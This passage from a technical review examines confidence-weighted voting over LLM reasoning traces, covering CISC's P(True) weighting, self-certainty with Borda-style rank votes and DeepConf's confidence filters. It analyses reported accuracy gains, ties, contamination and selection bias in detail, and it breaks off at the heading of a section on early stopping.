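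The 52.2% for verbal binary was presumably computed with half credit for tied pairs, which would put it barely above chance. The paper's formula gives ties no credit, but then the model would have had to rate the correct trace 1 and the wrong trace 0 in more than half of all pairs. That would be an excellent score, and it hardly fits an accuracy gain of 0.2%.

Even the 62.3% for P(True) is modest, but it is an average over all pairs, and P(True) is more reliable when the two traces' scores are far apart. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on MATH, the chance of picking the correct trace rose almost steadily with the gap between the scores.

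A small study of human judgements gives some idea of what P(True) detects. Two doctoral students read 90 MMLU-Pro traces without seeing the scores or the right answers, and marked reasoning that lowered their confidence in the result. They found such flaws in 67% of the traces that scored low relative to others for the same question, and in 33% of those that scored high. In 38% of the low-scoring traces and 13% of the high-scoring ones, the model reached a result that wasn't among the options and then picked an option anyway. Unfinished calculations appeared in 22% of the low-scoring traces and 2% of the high-scoring ones.

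These are visible signs that an attempt has gone wrong. A fluent argument from a false premise may show none of them, and the most common sign can't occur on a question without answer options. The students also read only traces from questions where CISC and the plain vote disagreed, so the percentages don't describe traces in general.

### What the gain depends on

Much of the gain comes from tuning T. When P(True) was used directly as the weight, without a softmax, 10 traces matched 14.8 plain ones instead of 18.6, and accuracy rose by 0.8%. The difference was larger with 30 traces, where the accuracy gain was 0.4% without the softmax and 0.9% with a tuned one. The held-out questions came from the same four sets as the test questions, so the experiment doesn't show how well a tuned temperature works on a new kind of question.

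This also helps explain the null result from 2022, when Wang and colleagues voted with 40 traces. Using response probability directly as a weight gained 0.6% with 10 traces but only 0.3% with 30. Tuning T raised the gain with 30 traces to 0.7%. So the newer models' scores were close together, as PaLM's were, but their order carried some information.

Taubenfeld and colleagues also tested a rule that uses P(True) only to break ties in the plain vote. It gained 1.3% with 5 traces and 0.7% with 10, compared with 1.6% and 1.1% for full CISC. Breaking ties alone therefore achieved most of the improvement in these small votes. Ties become rarer as the number of traces grows, so they are less likely to explain the 0.9% gain with 30 traces.

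Trusting only the trace with the highest P(True) lowered accuracy relative to the plain vote, by 1.9% with 5 traces and by 4.5% with 10. With more traces, there are more chances for a confidently wrong one to score highest.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* found the same pattern with a model fine-tuned to state its confidence. On TriviaQA, weighting votes by that confidence helped slightly, but choosing the most confident of 16 traces gave 77.75% accuracy, 0.8 points below the majority vote. None of the methods improved much with more than eight traces.

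The test sets responded quite differently. The discrimination figures here are averages over the nine models for P(True), calculated from the paper's individual results, and the other columns again use 10 traces:

| Test set | Within-question discrimination | Plain traces needed to match 10 | Relative accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.7% | 21.2 | 0.6% |
| MATH | 64.2% | 15.2 | 2.0% |
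| MMLU-Pro | 59.7% | 18.8 | 1.0% |
| Big-Bench-Hard | 57.4% | 19.0 | 0.9% |

Of the four benchmarks, P(True) separated correct from wrong traces best on GSM8K. GSM8K also had the largest saving in traces but the smallest gain in accuracy, probably because its problems are so easy that there was little room to improve. MATH had the largest gain in accuracy and the smallest saving. A saving of 40% or 50% in traces therefore doesn't indicate how many more questions a method will get right.

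Petullo, George and colleagues (2026), in *VecCISC*, reran CISC with a verbal rating between 0 and 1. They tested five models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, on five multiple-choice sets, with 20 traces per question. CISC beat the plain vote in 24 of the 25 combinations and tied in one. The gains ranged from 0 to 1.6 percentage points and averaged about 0.6. On the full GPQA set of 546 questions, CISC got between one and seven more answers right than the plain vote.

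Tuning helps explain the absence of losses. Petullo and colleagues tuned T separately for each model and test set, and where the ratings are useless, a high T gives the same result as the plain vote. But 24 wins are more than tuning alone would produce, so the ratings probably carried some information.

Whether CISC saves anything in practice depends heavily on whether the software can reuse the model's computations for the finished trace. Taubenfeld and colleagues counted a rating as adding very little computation because, with this reuse, the model has to process only about 20 more tokens and generate one. Petullo and colleagues instead made a separate call for each rating, sending the question and the whole trace again, and they estimate that these calls used 77% of all tokens. A plain vote could have drawn more than four times as many traces with the same number of tokens. Tokens that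 a model only reads usually cost less than tokens it writes, so the difference in money would be smaller. Petullo and colleagues also cut the rating calls by about a third, with little change in accuracy, by grouping similar traces that reach the same answer and rating one from each group.

The CISC experiment is also limited by its models, which date from 2024 and wrote traces of a few hundred tokens. Newer reasoning models write thousands and often check their own work, so they may already have corrected answers that P(True) would have marked as doubtful. The CISC results can't show whether this happens. Iwase and colleagues later found that P(True) ranged from useful to worse than chance on such models.

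## Self-certainty and rank-based voting

P(True) needs a second pass through the model for every trace. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a score that avoids this pass by using the probabilities the model computes while writing. The sequence probability that Wang and colleagues tried in 2022 also needs no extra pass, but it uses only the probability of the token picked at each step. Self-certainty uses the whole distribution over possible tokens.

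### Distance from a uniform distribution

At each step, self-certainty measures how far the model's next-token distribution is from a uniform one, in which every token is equally likely. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The trace score is its average over the n tokens of the trace:

$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_i) = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_i(j)\big)$$

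V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, U is the uniform distribution, and $p_i(j)$ is the probability of token j at step i. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, a single step can look like this:

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 | 1.20 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 |
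| 0.90, 0.098, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.67 |

In the fourth row, log(4 × 0.97) is 1.36 and log(4 × 0.01) is −3.22. Adding the first value to three times the second gives −8.30, and dividing by −4 gives a self-certainty of 2.08. This value is the same whichever token the program draws, but drawing one of the 1% tokens instead of the likely one divides the sequence probability by 97.

The last row scores highest even though its top token has a probability of only 90%. Every token in the vocabulary counts equally in the average, so the score depends heavily on how low the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are. Real vocabularies often have more than 100,000 tokens, nearly all of them implausible at any given step.

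The unlikely tokens do seem to carry information. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested several scores on five reasoning models with AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. Self-certainty had an average within-question AUROC of 0.615, compared with 0.528 for the log-probability of the top token and 0.532 for negative entropy. (They averaged over the 20 most likely tokens only, a shortcut that DeepConf also takes.)

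Kang and colleagues also prove that a small training step towards a particular token raises self-certainty at that position exactly when the token's probability exceeds the sum of the squares of all the token probabilities. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that sum is 0.46, so training on the first token raises self-certainty and training on the second lowers it at first. Ordinary training therefore tends to raise self-certainty on the tokens it teaches. But training on a wrong token that the model already favors also raises self-certainty, so the theorem doesn't explain why correct traces should score higher than wrong ones.

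### What the first experiments measured

Kang and colleagues ran most of their tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They sampled up to 64 traces per question and returned the answer from the trace with the highest score. On LiveBench-Math, a set of mathematics questions released after the model, self-certainty was the only score whose accuracy kept rising up to 64 traces. Accuracy with the other scores, including entropy and perplexity, levelled off or declined after 16 traces. Perplexity ranks traces exactly as length-normalized probability does.

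They found that the other scores favored long responses, while self-certainty hardly depended on length. Perplexity also favored responses that never reached an answer, often because the model had started repeating itself. This second weakness matters little for voting, because a trace without an answer isn't counted.

In one example, Kang and colleagues compare two continuations of a solution that has reached x² − 12x + 16 = 0. One wrongly factors the left side as (x − 4)², and the other applies the quadratic formula correctly. Self-certainty averages 14.49 for the wrong continuation and 17.02 for the correct one, while the wrong one scores slightly better on perplexity. The gap in self-certainty is present from the first token, and Kang and colleagues conclude that the score can detect correct reasoning very early. Zhou and colleagues' results don't support this as a general rule. Over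 the first 1,000 tokens of a trace, a closely related score had an average within-question AUROC of 0.500, which is chance level.

Kang and colleagues' main evidence that self-certainty separates correct traces from incorrect ones is a histogram of traces from the second-hardest level of the MATH test set, in which correct traces tend to score higher. But the histogram pools traces from different questions, and they also found that average self-certainty falls as questions get harder, for correct and incorrect traces alike. Some of the separation may therefore arise because easier questions have both higher scores and more correct traces. Zhou and colleagues measured the effects between and within questions separately. Of two questions that a model answered with different accuracy, the easier one had the higher average self-certainty 73% of the time. Within a question, a correct trace outscored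 an incorrect one about 62% of the time.

### Why the highest-scoring trace can lose

If a score were pure noise, the highest-scoring trace would be a random trace, and its expected accuracy would equal pass@1. Majority voting is much more accurate than pass@1 on any question where the correct answer has a clear lead. So selecting the top trace by a weak score beats voting only if it improves on pass@1 by more than voting does.

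On MATH with 64 traces, taking the first readable answer was right 49.09% of the time. The trace with the highest self-certainty was right 56.70% of the time, and the majority vote 63.40%. Choosing by self-certainty therefore improved accuracy by a little over half as much as voting did. Kang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to traces with spuriously high scores. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem with 256 traces from newer models, where choosing the top trace gave 73.85% accuracy and majority voting 78.71%.

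More samples don't necessarily solve this. *Majority of the Bests*, by Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, makes the same point about reward models, which are separate models trained to grade answers. If the grades are imperfect, the chance of picking a correct answer may not approach 1 as the number of samples grows.

### Votes that depend on rank

Kang and colleagues combine the score with the vote count by a rule based on the Borda count, an election method in which higher places on a ballot earn more points. They rank the N traces for a question by self-certainty, with rank 1 for the highest, and give the trace at rank r a vote of

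$$v(r) = (N - r + 1)^p$$

The answer with the largest total wins. With p = 0, every vote is 1, so the method is the same as majority voting. As p grows, the top-ranked trace increasingly determines the result.

Suppose five traces give answers A, B, A, B and B, in order of self-certainty, and A is correct:

| Rank | Answer | p = 0 | p = 0.3 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1.62 | 6.90 |
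| 2 | B | 1 | 1.52 | 5.28 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 1.39 | 3.74 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 1.23 | 2.30 |
| 5 | B | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total for A | | 2 | 3.01 | 10.64 |
| Total for B | | 3 | 3.75 | 8.58 |

B wins the majority vote and still wins at p = 0.3, but A wins at p = 1.2.

When p is a whole number, a trace's vote is proportional to the chance that none of p traces drawn at random from the same pool, with repeats allowed, outranks it.

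Adding a constant to every score also leaves the ranks unchanged, but it can change the result of a vote weighted by raw scores. This matters for self-certainty because Kang and colleagues mention a second version, based on cross-entropy, that is higher by a constant log V, where V is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the difference is about 11.8.

With p = 1 and only two answers, the result depends only on the share s of correct traces and the AUROC, A, for that question. Over many traces, the correct answer wins if

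$$(2A-1)\,s(1-s) > \tfrac{1}{2} - s$$

At an AUROC of 0.615, the correct answer needs about 44.3% of the traces, instead of 50%, to win a rank vote with p = 1. Even with a perfect ranking it needs 29.3%, so it can't win if only a fifth of the traces reach it.

### Results on four test sets

The table gives accuracies in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over five repetitions. The last four columns are rank votes with different exponents. The task in CRUXEval-O is to predict the output of short Python programs.

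| Test set | Traces | Highest self-certainty | Majority vote | p = 0.3 | p = 0.7 | p = 1.2 | p = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 8 | 20.87 | 22.50 | 23.69 | 23.59 | 23.21 | 22.45 |
| LiveBench-Math | 32 | 22.01 | 26.25 | 26.47 | 26.36 | 26.69 | 26.41 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 87.32 | 89.42 | 89.57 | 89.51 | 89.51 | 89.13 |
| GSM8K | 64 | 88.90 | 90.99 | 91.07 | 91.04 | 90.95 | 90.90 |
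| MATH | 8 | 54.63 | 58.60 | 59.04 | 59.04 | 58.86 | 57.94 |
| MATH | 64 | 56.70 | 63.40 | 63.60 | 63.85 | 64.10 | 60.02 |
| CRUXEval-O | 8 | 45.38 | 47.58 | 47.94 | 47.85 | 47.93 | 47.25 |
| CRUXEval-O | 64 | 45.83 | 50.42 | 50.42 | 50.65 | 50.85 | 51.23 |

The 60.02% for p = 2.0 on MATH is probably a misprint, because the axis in the paper's plot of the same experiment starts at about 62.8%. The other differences from majority voting are small. The gain of 0.70 points on MATH with 64 traces and p = 1.2 is 35 more correct answers out of 5,000.

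A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained to check mathematical solutions step by step reached 95.15% on GSM8K by picking one of the 64 traces, which shows there was more to gain on that benchmark. The model did worse than the majority vote on CRUXEval-O, which is outside its specialty.

On MATH, Kang and colleagues also compared the rank vote with two simpler ways of using the same scores:

| Traces | Majority vote | Highest average self-certainty per answer | Highest summed self-certainty per answer | Borda, p = 0.5 | Borda, p = 1.2 |
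|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 58.60 | 46.92 | 59.06 | 59.08 | 58.86 |
| 64 | 63.40 | 32.94 | 63.51 | 63.71 | 64.10 |

Averaging the scores for each answer ignores how many traces gave it, which also hurt accuracy in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Averaging does worse with more traces because they include more stray answers with high confidence scores. Summing stays close to majority voting because most scores are similar. With 8 traces, the sum and the rank vote gained almost exactly the same amount. Nearly equal weights do little except break ties, so tie-breaking probably accounts for most of the gain with so few traces, as it did for P(True). With 64 traces, ties are rarer, and the rank vote at p = 1.2 gained 0.70 points while the sum gained 0.11.

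Kang and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, in a single run on the 1,131 MATH problems of medium difficulty. With 4 traces and p = 0.3, accuracy rose from 83.64% to 84.79%, a gain of 13 problems. All of this gain must come from ties, because at that setting any two votes add up to at least 2.23, which is more than the strongest single vote of 1.52. With 64 traces and p = 1.2, accuracy rose from 87.62% to 88.06%, a gain of five problems.

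### How much the choice of p matters

Kang and colleagues tested values of the exponent p from 0 to 2 on MATH. The best value rose from 0.5 with 8 traces to 1.2 with 64. They suggest 0.3 for up to 16 traces and 1.2 for 32 or more, but prefer tuning p on a few hundred validation questions from the same task. Their published comparison reports results for several exponents on the test questions, so anyone who picks the best exponent for each test set is tuning p on the test answers.

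Across the eight rows of the four-benchmark table, picking the best of the four exponents p separately for each row beats majority voting by 0.52 points on average. About two thirds of this gain remains without any tuning, provided that p isn't too large. Holding p fixed at 0.3, 0.7 or 1.2 gives an average gain of 0.33 to 0.37 points, but at p = 2.0 the rank vote lost to majority voting on all four sets with 8 traces.

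The evidence for self-certainty over other token scores is weaker. On the 1,324 hardest MATH problems, Kang and colleagues put five scores through the same rank vote, again in a single run. Majority voting got 37.99%. With the better of two exponents for each score, self-certainty reached 39.43% and Gini impurity, a score based on the squared token probabilities, reached 39.35%. The difference is one problem. At p = 0.5, both Gini impurity and entropy did better than self-certainty. (The paper credits the 39.43% to p = 1.2 in one place and to p = 2.0 in another.)

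Zhou and colleagues better test whether the gain depends on tuning, because they used p = 1.2 for every model and test set. With 256 traces, the self-certainty rank vote raised average accuracy from 78.71% to 79.63%. Most of the gain came from AIME 2024, where accuracy rose by 2.37 points, compared with 0.18 on AIME 2025 and 0.21 on GPQA-Diamond. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs of contamination on it.

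They also ran a rank vote with p = 1 on the logit gap, the difference in log-probability between the most likely and twentieth most likely tokens. The logit gap distinguished correct from incorrect traces about as well as self-certainty. The three models with a within-question AUROC above 0.64 gained between 0.7 and 1.6 points. GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUROC of 0.529, lost 0.2 points. A fifth model had little room to improve, since its majority vote was already right 91% of the time. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also had little room for improvement when it used several confidence scores in a Borda vote. GPT-OSS-20B's majority vote already reached 96.7% on AIME, and the differences between the scores were small.

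## DeepConf on finished traces: local confidence scores and the 10% filter

Rank-based voting keeps every trace and changes how much each one counts. DeepConf, which Fu and colleagues introduced in August 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026, can discard 90% of the traces before the vote. It can also score a trace by its lowest-confidence stretch of text or its last one, instead of by its average confidence. One version of DeepConf stops low-confidence traces while the model is still writing, but the accuracy of the scores is easiest to judge on finished traces, because every voting rule then works with the same answers.

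### Confidence at a single token

At each step i, Fu and colleagues take the k most likely tokens and average their log-probabilities with a minus sign:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

Token confidence is the average negative log-probability of the k most likely tokens at a position. It is higher for a peaked distribution than for a flat one because the k tokens share a total probability of at most 1. If the top token takes nearly all of it, the others have tiny probabilities, and their large negative logarithms raise the average. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give (0.01 + 4.61)/2 = 2.31, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69.

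The experiments use k = 20. If 20 tokens shared all the probability equally, the score would be log 20, or about 3.0. Real scores are much higher, with trace averages on HMMT 2025 mostly between about 14 and 22. If the top token has almost all the probability, a score of 17 means that the other 19 have a typical probability of about 2 in 100 million, while a score of 16 means about 5 in 100 million. Differences between traces therefore depend largely on how little probability the model assigns to the alternatives to its top token.

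Token confidence is almost the same quantity as self-certainty, but it averages over 20 tokens instead of the whole vocabulary and does not subtract the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Omitting this constant leaves the weights closer together relative to their size.

### Scoring a whole trace

The simplest trace score is the mean of $C_i$ over all tokens. Fu and colleagues object that this mean can hide a local breakdown in a long trace. They observed sharp drops in confidence where a model keeps writing words such as "wait", "however" and "think again", and they found that errors tend to follow. To locate these drops, they average token confidence over a sliding window of the last n tokens, usually 2,048:

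$$C_{G_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=i-n+1}^{i} C_t$$

Each new token moves the window forward by one, so neighboring windows overlap almost completely. The main scores are:

| Score | Calculation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | average over the whole trace | simple baseline |
| Lowest window | smallest of the window averages | one breakdown can ruin a solution |
| Bottom 10% | mean of the lowest tenth of the window averages | also picks up breakdowns, with less weight on a single window |
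| Tail | average over the last 2,048 tokens | the last steps lead to the answer, and reasoning often gets worse late in a trace |

They also tried the first and last 10% of a trace's tokens, the lowest half of the windows, and shorter windows.

These scores can rank the same traces differently. For example, two traces might each have 20,480 tokens. One has a confidence of 17, except for 2,048 tokens in the middle where it drops to 12. The other stays at 16.4.

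| Trace | Mean | Lowest window | Bottom 10% | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weak stretch | 16.5 | 12.0 | 13.1 | 17.0 |
| Steady | 16.4 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 16.4 |

The mean and tail scores rank the trace with the weak middle stretch above the steady one, while the window scores reverse that order. Which ranking is better depends on what happened in that stretch. A passage full of "wait" may lead to an error, but it may also be where the model finds and corrects one. The tail score partly accounts for such corrections, because a model that has recovered may finish confidently.

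To support the local scores, Fu and colleagues plot histograms of the scores for 4,096 traces from each of the 30 HMMT problems. Correct and wrong traces lie further apart under the bottom-10% and tail scores than under the mean. But the histograms pool traces from all problems, which is also a weakness of Kang and colleagues' self-certainty histogram, so accuracy after voting is better evidence.

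### The experiment

Fu and colleagues tested five open-weight reasoning models: DeepSeek-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B trained on outputs from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They ran all five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, BRUMO 2025 and HMMT 2025, and also ran the three DeepSeek and Qwen models on GPQA-Diamond, for a total of 23 model–dataset pairs.

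For every problem, each model generated 4,096 complete traces. Each run draws 512 of them and applies every voting rule to the same draw. The published accuracies are averages over 64 runs. The paper's token counts imply that DeepSeek-8B's traces on AIME 2025 average about 26,000 tokens, so the tail score covers the last 8% of a trace of that length.

A filter keeps either the top 90% of the 512 traces or the top 10%, which is about 51. The surviving traces still vote with their scores as weights. In the paper's illustration, five traces give the answers 109, 103, 109, 104 and 98, with scores of 17, 15, 13, 11 and 9. Without a filter, 109 wins with 17 + 13 = 30 points. The strict filter keeps only the first trace, and 109 wins again. (The published diagram averages the two scores for 109 instead of adding them, which would produce a tie with 103 at 15 points. The paper's formula adds them,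 and so does the later reimplementation by Iwase and colleagues.)

### Weighting barely changes the vote

Majority voting averages 83.0% over the 23 pairs. The table gives the averages for the other rules, in percent:

| Score | All traces, weighted | Top 90%, weighted | Top 10%, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 83.0 | 83.1 | 83.9 |
| Lowest window | 83.0 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| Bottom 10% | 83.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |
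| Tail, last 2,048 tokens | 83.2 | 83.3 | 84.5 |
| Last 10% of tokens | 83.1 | 83.4 | 84.6 |
| First 10% of tokens | 83.0 | 82.9 | 81.9 |

Weighting by the mean score changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points in any of the 23 pairs. Weighting by the tail score did slightly better, but its largest effect was a gain of 1.5 points, for GPT-OSS-120B on BRUMO 2025. The effects are probably small because the scores are close together relative to their size. A trace with a score of 20 counts only a third more than one with a score of 15, and the average scores of correct and wrong traces are much closer than that.

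*Believe Your Model* (2026) found that filtering by confidence raised correct traces' share of the vote much more than weighting did for DeepSeek-8B on HMMT 2025. It used 128 traces per question and a different kind of filter from DeepConf's, one that models the confidence scores as a mixture of bell curves. Correct traces had 60.4% of the plain vote, 61.6% after weighting and 76.7% after filtering. Weighting worked as if each correct trace counted 1.05 times as much as a wrong one, which is seldom enough to change the winner. Filtering worked as if a correct trace were about 2.2 times as likely to survive as a wrong one.

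*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its method beat majority voting by 5.4%, DeepConf's mean weighting by 4.8%, and DeepConf's tail score with a 10% filter by 1.7%. By subtraction, mean weighting beat majority voting by about 0.6%, and the tail score with the filter beat it by about 3.7%.

Filtering by confidence in the first 10% of tokens works almost like a control, since the opening of a trace mostly restates the problem and explores possible approaches. It scored 1.1 points lower than majority voting, as expected when a strict filter uses a weak score.

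Among the other scores, filtering matters more than which score is used. The plain mean, which Fu and colleagues designed the local scores to improve on, gains 0.9 points with a 10% filter, and the best local score gains 1.6.

### Gains and losses from the 10% filter

The average gain of 1.5 points for the tail filter comes from very uneven results. These are its changes from majority voting, in percentage points:

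| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | +6.6 | +5.1 | +0.1 | +14.3 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +6.6 | −6.9 | +0.5 | +3.8 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.1 | +0.1 | −2.1 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | +0.6 | −2.7 | −1.7 | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.7 | +2.9 | +2.7 | −4.0 | not tested |

On HMMT 2025, filtering raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy from 69.6% under majority voting to 83.9%, a gain of more than four problems out of 30. It lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. When the filter used the mean score instead, DeepSeek-8B reached 84.3% and GPT-OSS-120B fell to 80.3%, so the smaller model went from 23 points behind to 4 points ahead.

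DeepSeek-8B accounts for most of the tail filter's average gain. It contributes 27.6 points of the 34.0-point net gain summed over the 23 pairs. The other four models gain about 0.4 points per pair.

The gains are also concentrated in AIME 2024, which contributes 18.0 points across the five models. The 14 pairs that involve neither DeepSeek-8B nor AIME 2024 lose 0.4 points on average. Excluding the best results after seeing them biases this average against the filter, so it doesn't estimate how the filter would do on a new model. But there was already reason to be careful with AIME 2024, because there are signs that its problems were in the models' training data. If a model has partly memorized a solution, the traces that follow it may well be both confident and correct, which would make a confidence filter look better than it would on new problems. Zhou and colleagues also found their largest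 gains from self-certainty on AIME 2024.

Fu and colleagues report that the lowest-window filter raised accuracy on 12 of the 20 mathematics pairs and lowered it on eight. The changes averaged +1.2 points and ranged from −4.7 to +9.4. These counts compare each rule's best accuracy over all vote sizes from 1 to 512. When both rules use all 512 traces, 14 pairs gain and six lose. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to cases where confidence concentrates on a wrong answer.

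Switching to another confidence score doesn't always prevent the harm. The paper's tables report nine scores with a 10% filter, and all nine did worse than majority voting for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, by 4.7 to 8.8 points, and for GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT 2025, by 0.3 to 12.6 points.

### Results on graduate-level science

GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a single question matters much less than in a competition with 30. The changes from filtering are smaller there, and their sign depends on the score. The table again gives differences from majority voting with a 10% filter:

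| Score | DeepSeek-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail, last 2,048 tokens | +1.5 | +1.9 | +0.3 |
| Last 10% of tokens | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Lowest window | −0.6 | +1.7 | +0.5 |
| Mean | −0.9 | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| Bottom 10% | −1.9 | −1.1 | −2.2 |

On GPQA-Diamond, both scores from the end of the trace improved accuracy for all three models, but the largest gain, 1.9 points, amounts to fewer than four questions. The tail score is also less local here than in mathematics, because Qwen3-8B's traces average about 7,400 tokens and the last 2,048 make up more than a quarter of that.

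On this test set, discarding the tenth of traces with the lowest bottom-10% scores unexpectedly lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 63.8% to 60.8%. Losing a random tenth of 512 votes would hardly matter, so the discarded traces must have included many correct ones on closely contested questions. Yet discarding a tenth by the lowest-window score, which uses the same windows, raised accuracy slightly. The loss may therefore come from some detail of how the bottom-10% score is calculated, rather than from low-confidence passages being a sign of good reasoning.

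### How many traces to keep

Fu and colleagues also varied the retention rate for the lowest-window score, using the three DeepSeek and Qwen models on the four mathematics competitions. The following averages over the competitions use the best accuracy that each rule reached at any vote size:

| Traces kept | DeepSeek-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, majority vote | 83.0 | 76.4 | 81.3 |
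| 90% | 83.3 | 76.7 | 81.5 |
| 75% | 83.5 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| 50% | 84.8 | 77.1 | 82.5 |
| 25% | 86.6 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| 10% | 88.3 | 77.5 | 82.1 |

DeepSeek-8B did better each time the filter got stricter. The two Qwen models did best on average when the filter kept a quarter of the traces. There are large differences behind these averages. On AIME 2025, for example, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 82.7% when the filter kept 90% of the traces to 77.9% when it kept 10%. The comparison doesn't include the GPT-OSS models, for which the strict filter was least reliable.

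The filter's measured gain also depends on the vote size. Qwen3-32B's majority vote on AIME 2024 was right 87.8% of the time at its best size, but only 85.3% of the time with 512 traces. Larger votes do worse on questions where a wrong answer is the most common one. The lowest-window filter with 10% retention therefore seems to gain 4.8 points over majority voting if both start with 512 traces, but only 2.4 if each uses its best size.

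Fu and colleagues describe DeepConf as needing no hyperparameter tuning and offer two standard retention rates. They suggest 10% when a few reliable traces are likely to be enough, and 90% when the model may be confident in wrong answers. But someone without the answer key doesn't know which situation applies. The 90% setting is safe mainly because it changes so little. With the lowest-window score, it changed accuracy on the 20 mathematics pairs by between −0.2 and +0.7 points.

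### From 97.0% to 99.9% on 30 problems

In DeepConf's best-known result, GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.9% on AIME 2025 when the filter kept the top 10% of traces by tail score, compared with 97.0% for majority voting. The average number of problems solved rose from 29.1 to almost all 30.

Over 64 runs on 30 problems, each rule gave 1,920 final answers. Majority voting got about 58 wrong, and the filtered vote got one or two wrong. A single problem could account for nearly all of this difference if majority voting missed it in about 58 of the 64 runs and the filtered vote almost always got it right.

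The 64 runs reduce only part of the uncertainty about this gain. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits such uncertainty into two parts. If D is the difference between two voting rules on one problem, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[D] = \mathrm{Var}_{x}\big[\mathrm{E}_{\epsilon}[D]\big] + \mathrm{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\epsilon}[D]\big]$$

Here x is the problem and ε is the random draw of traces. The first term is data noise, the variation in gain between problems that remains even after averaging over infinitely many draws. The second is prediction noise, which comes from the random draw. Repeating the vote 64 times divides the second term by 64 but doesn't reduce the first.

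In comparisons between models, Wang usually found more prediction noise than data noise, so averaging over repeated runs is well worth doing. But after votes of 512 traces and 64 repetitions, very little prediction noise remains. If a single problem accounts for the gain on AIME 2025, the difference is about 0.9 for that problem and 0 for the other 29. The average gain is 2.9 points, and its standard error over problems is also about 2.9 points. Repeating the vote another thousand times wouldn't reduce that standard error.

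Error bars are hard to calculate so close to a perfect score. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note that the usual interval has zero width when every answer is right, because the estimated variance p(1 − p) is zero. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works better with small samples. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 88.6% to 100% for 30 correct answers out of 30, and from 83.3% to 99.4% for 29 out of 30. These intervals describe each rule's accuracy separately. Comparing the rules on the same problems is a more sensitive test, but a difference on one problem isn't much evidence with either method.

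The 14.3-point gain for DeepSeek-8B on HMMT 2025 is harder to attribute to the choice of problems. If it came entirely from about four problems changing from always wrong to always right, its standard error would be about 6 points. But that calculation treats the gain as the only comparison, when it was one of the largest changes among many.

### Picking the best of many filters

Besides majority voting, the paper's detailed tables cover 25 combinations of score and retention rate. Across 23 model–dataset pairs, these combinations give 575 accuracies. Even if no combination were really better than majority voting, some accuracies would be well above it by chance, and readers are most likely to notice the highest ones.

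The 99.9% accuracy is the best of the 25 results for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025. With the 10% filter, the nine confidence scores gave accuracies between 97.4% and 99.9%. Their median, 98.0%, beat the majority vote by about one percentage point, equivalent to about a third of a problem.

The same effect appears across all 23 pairs. The nine strict filters gain 0.9 points on average, and the best of them, which uses the last 10% of tokens, gains 1.6. Choosing the best of the nine separately for each pair would gain 2.9 points, but that choice requires already knowing the answers.

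*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this kind of bias in programs that repeatedly propose new instructions for a model and keep the ones that score best. After 19 rounds, the gain measured on the test items used for selection was too high by 10.8 points with 16 items, 6.1 with 64 and 1.8 with 256. Gains measured on separate items had almost no bias. The bias in DeepConf's results is probably smaller, because choosing once among 25 filters involves much less selection than 19 rounds.

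DeepConf's own tables allow a rough version of this check. A researcher choosing a strict filter by its average accuracy on AIME 2024 over the five models would have found a tie for first place between the filters using the mean and the last 10% of tokens, each 4.2 points above majority voting. On the three 2025 competitions, the last-10% filter gained 1.0 points on average and the mean filter gained 0.05.

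## DeepConf during generation: stopping low-confidence traces early

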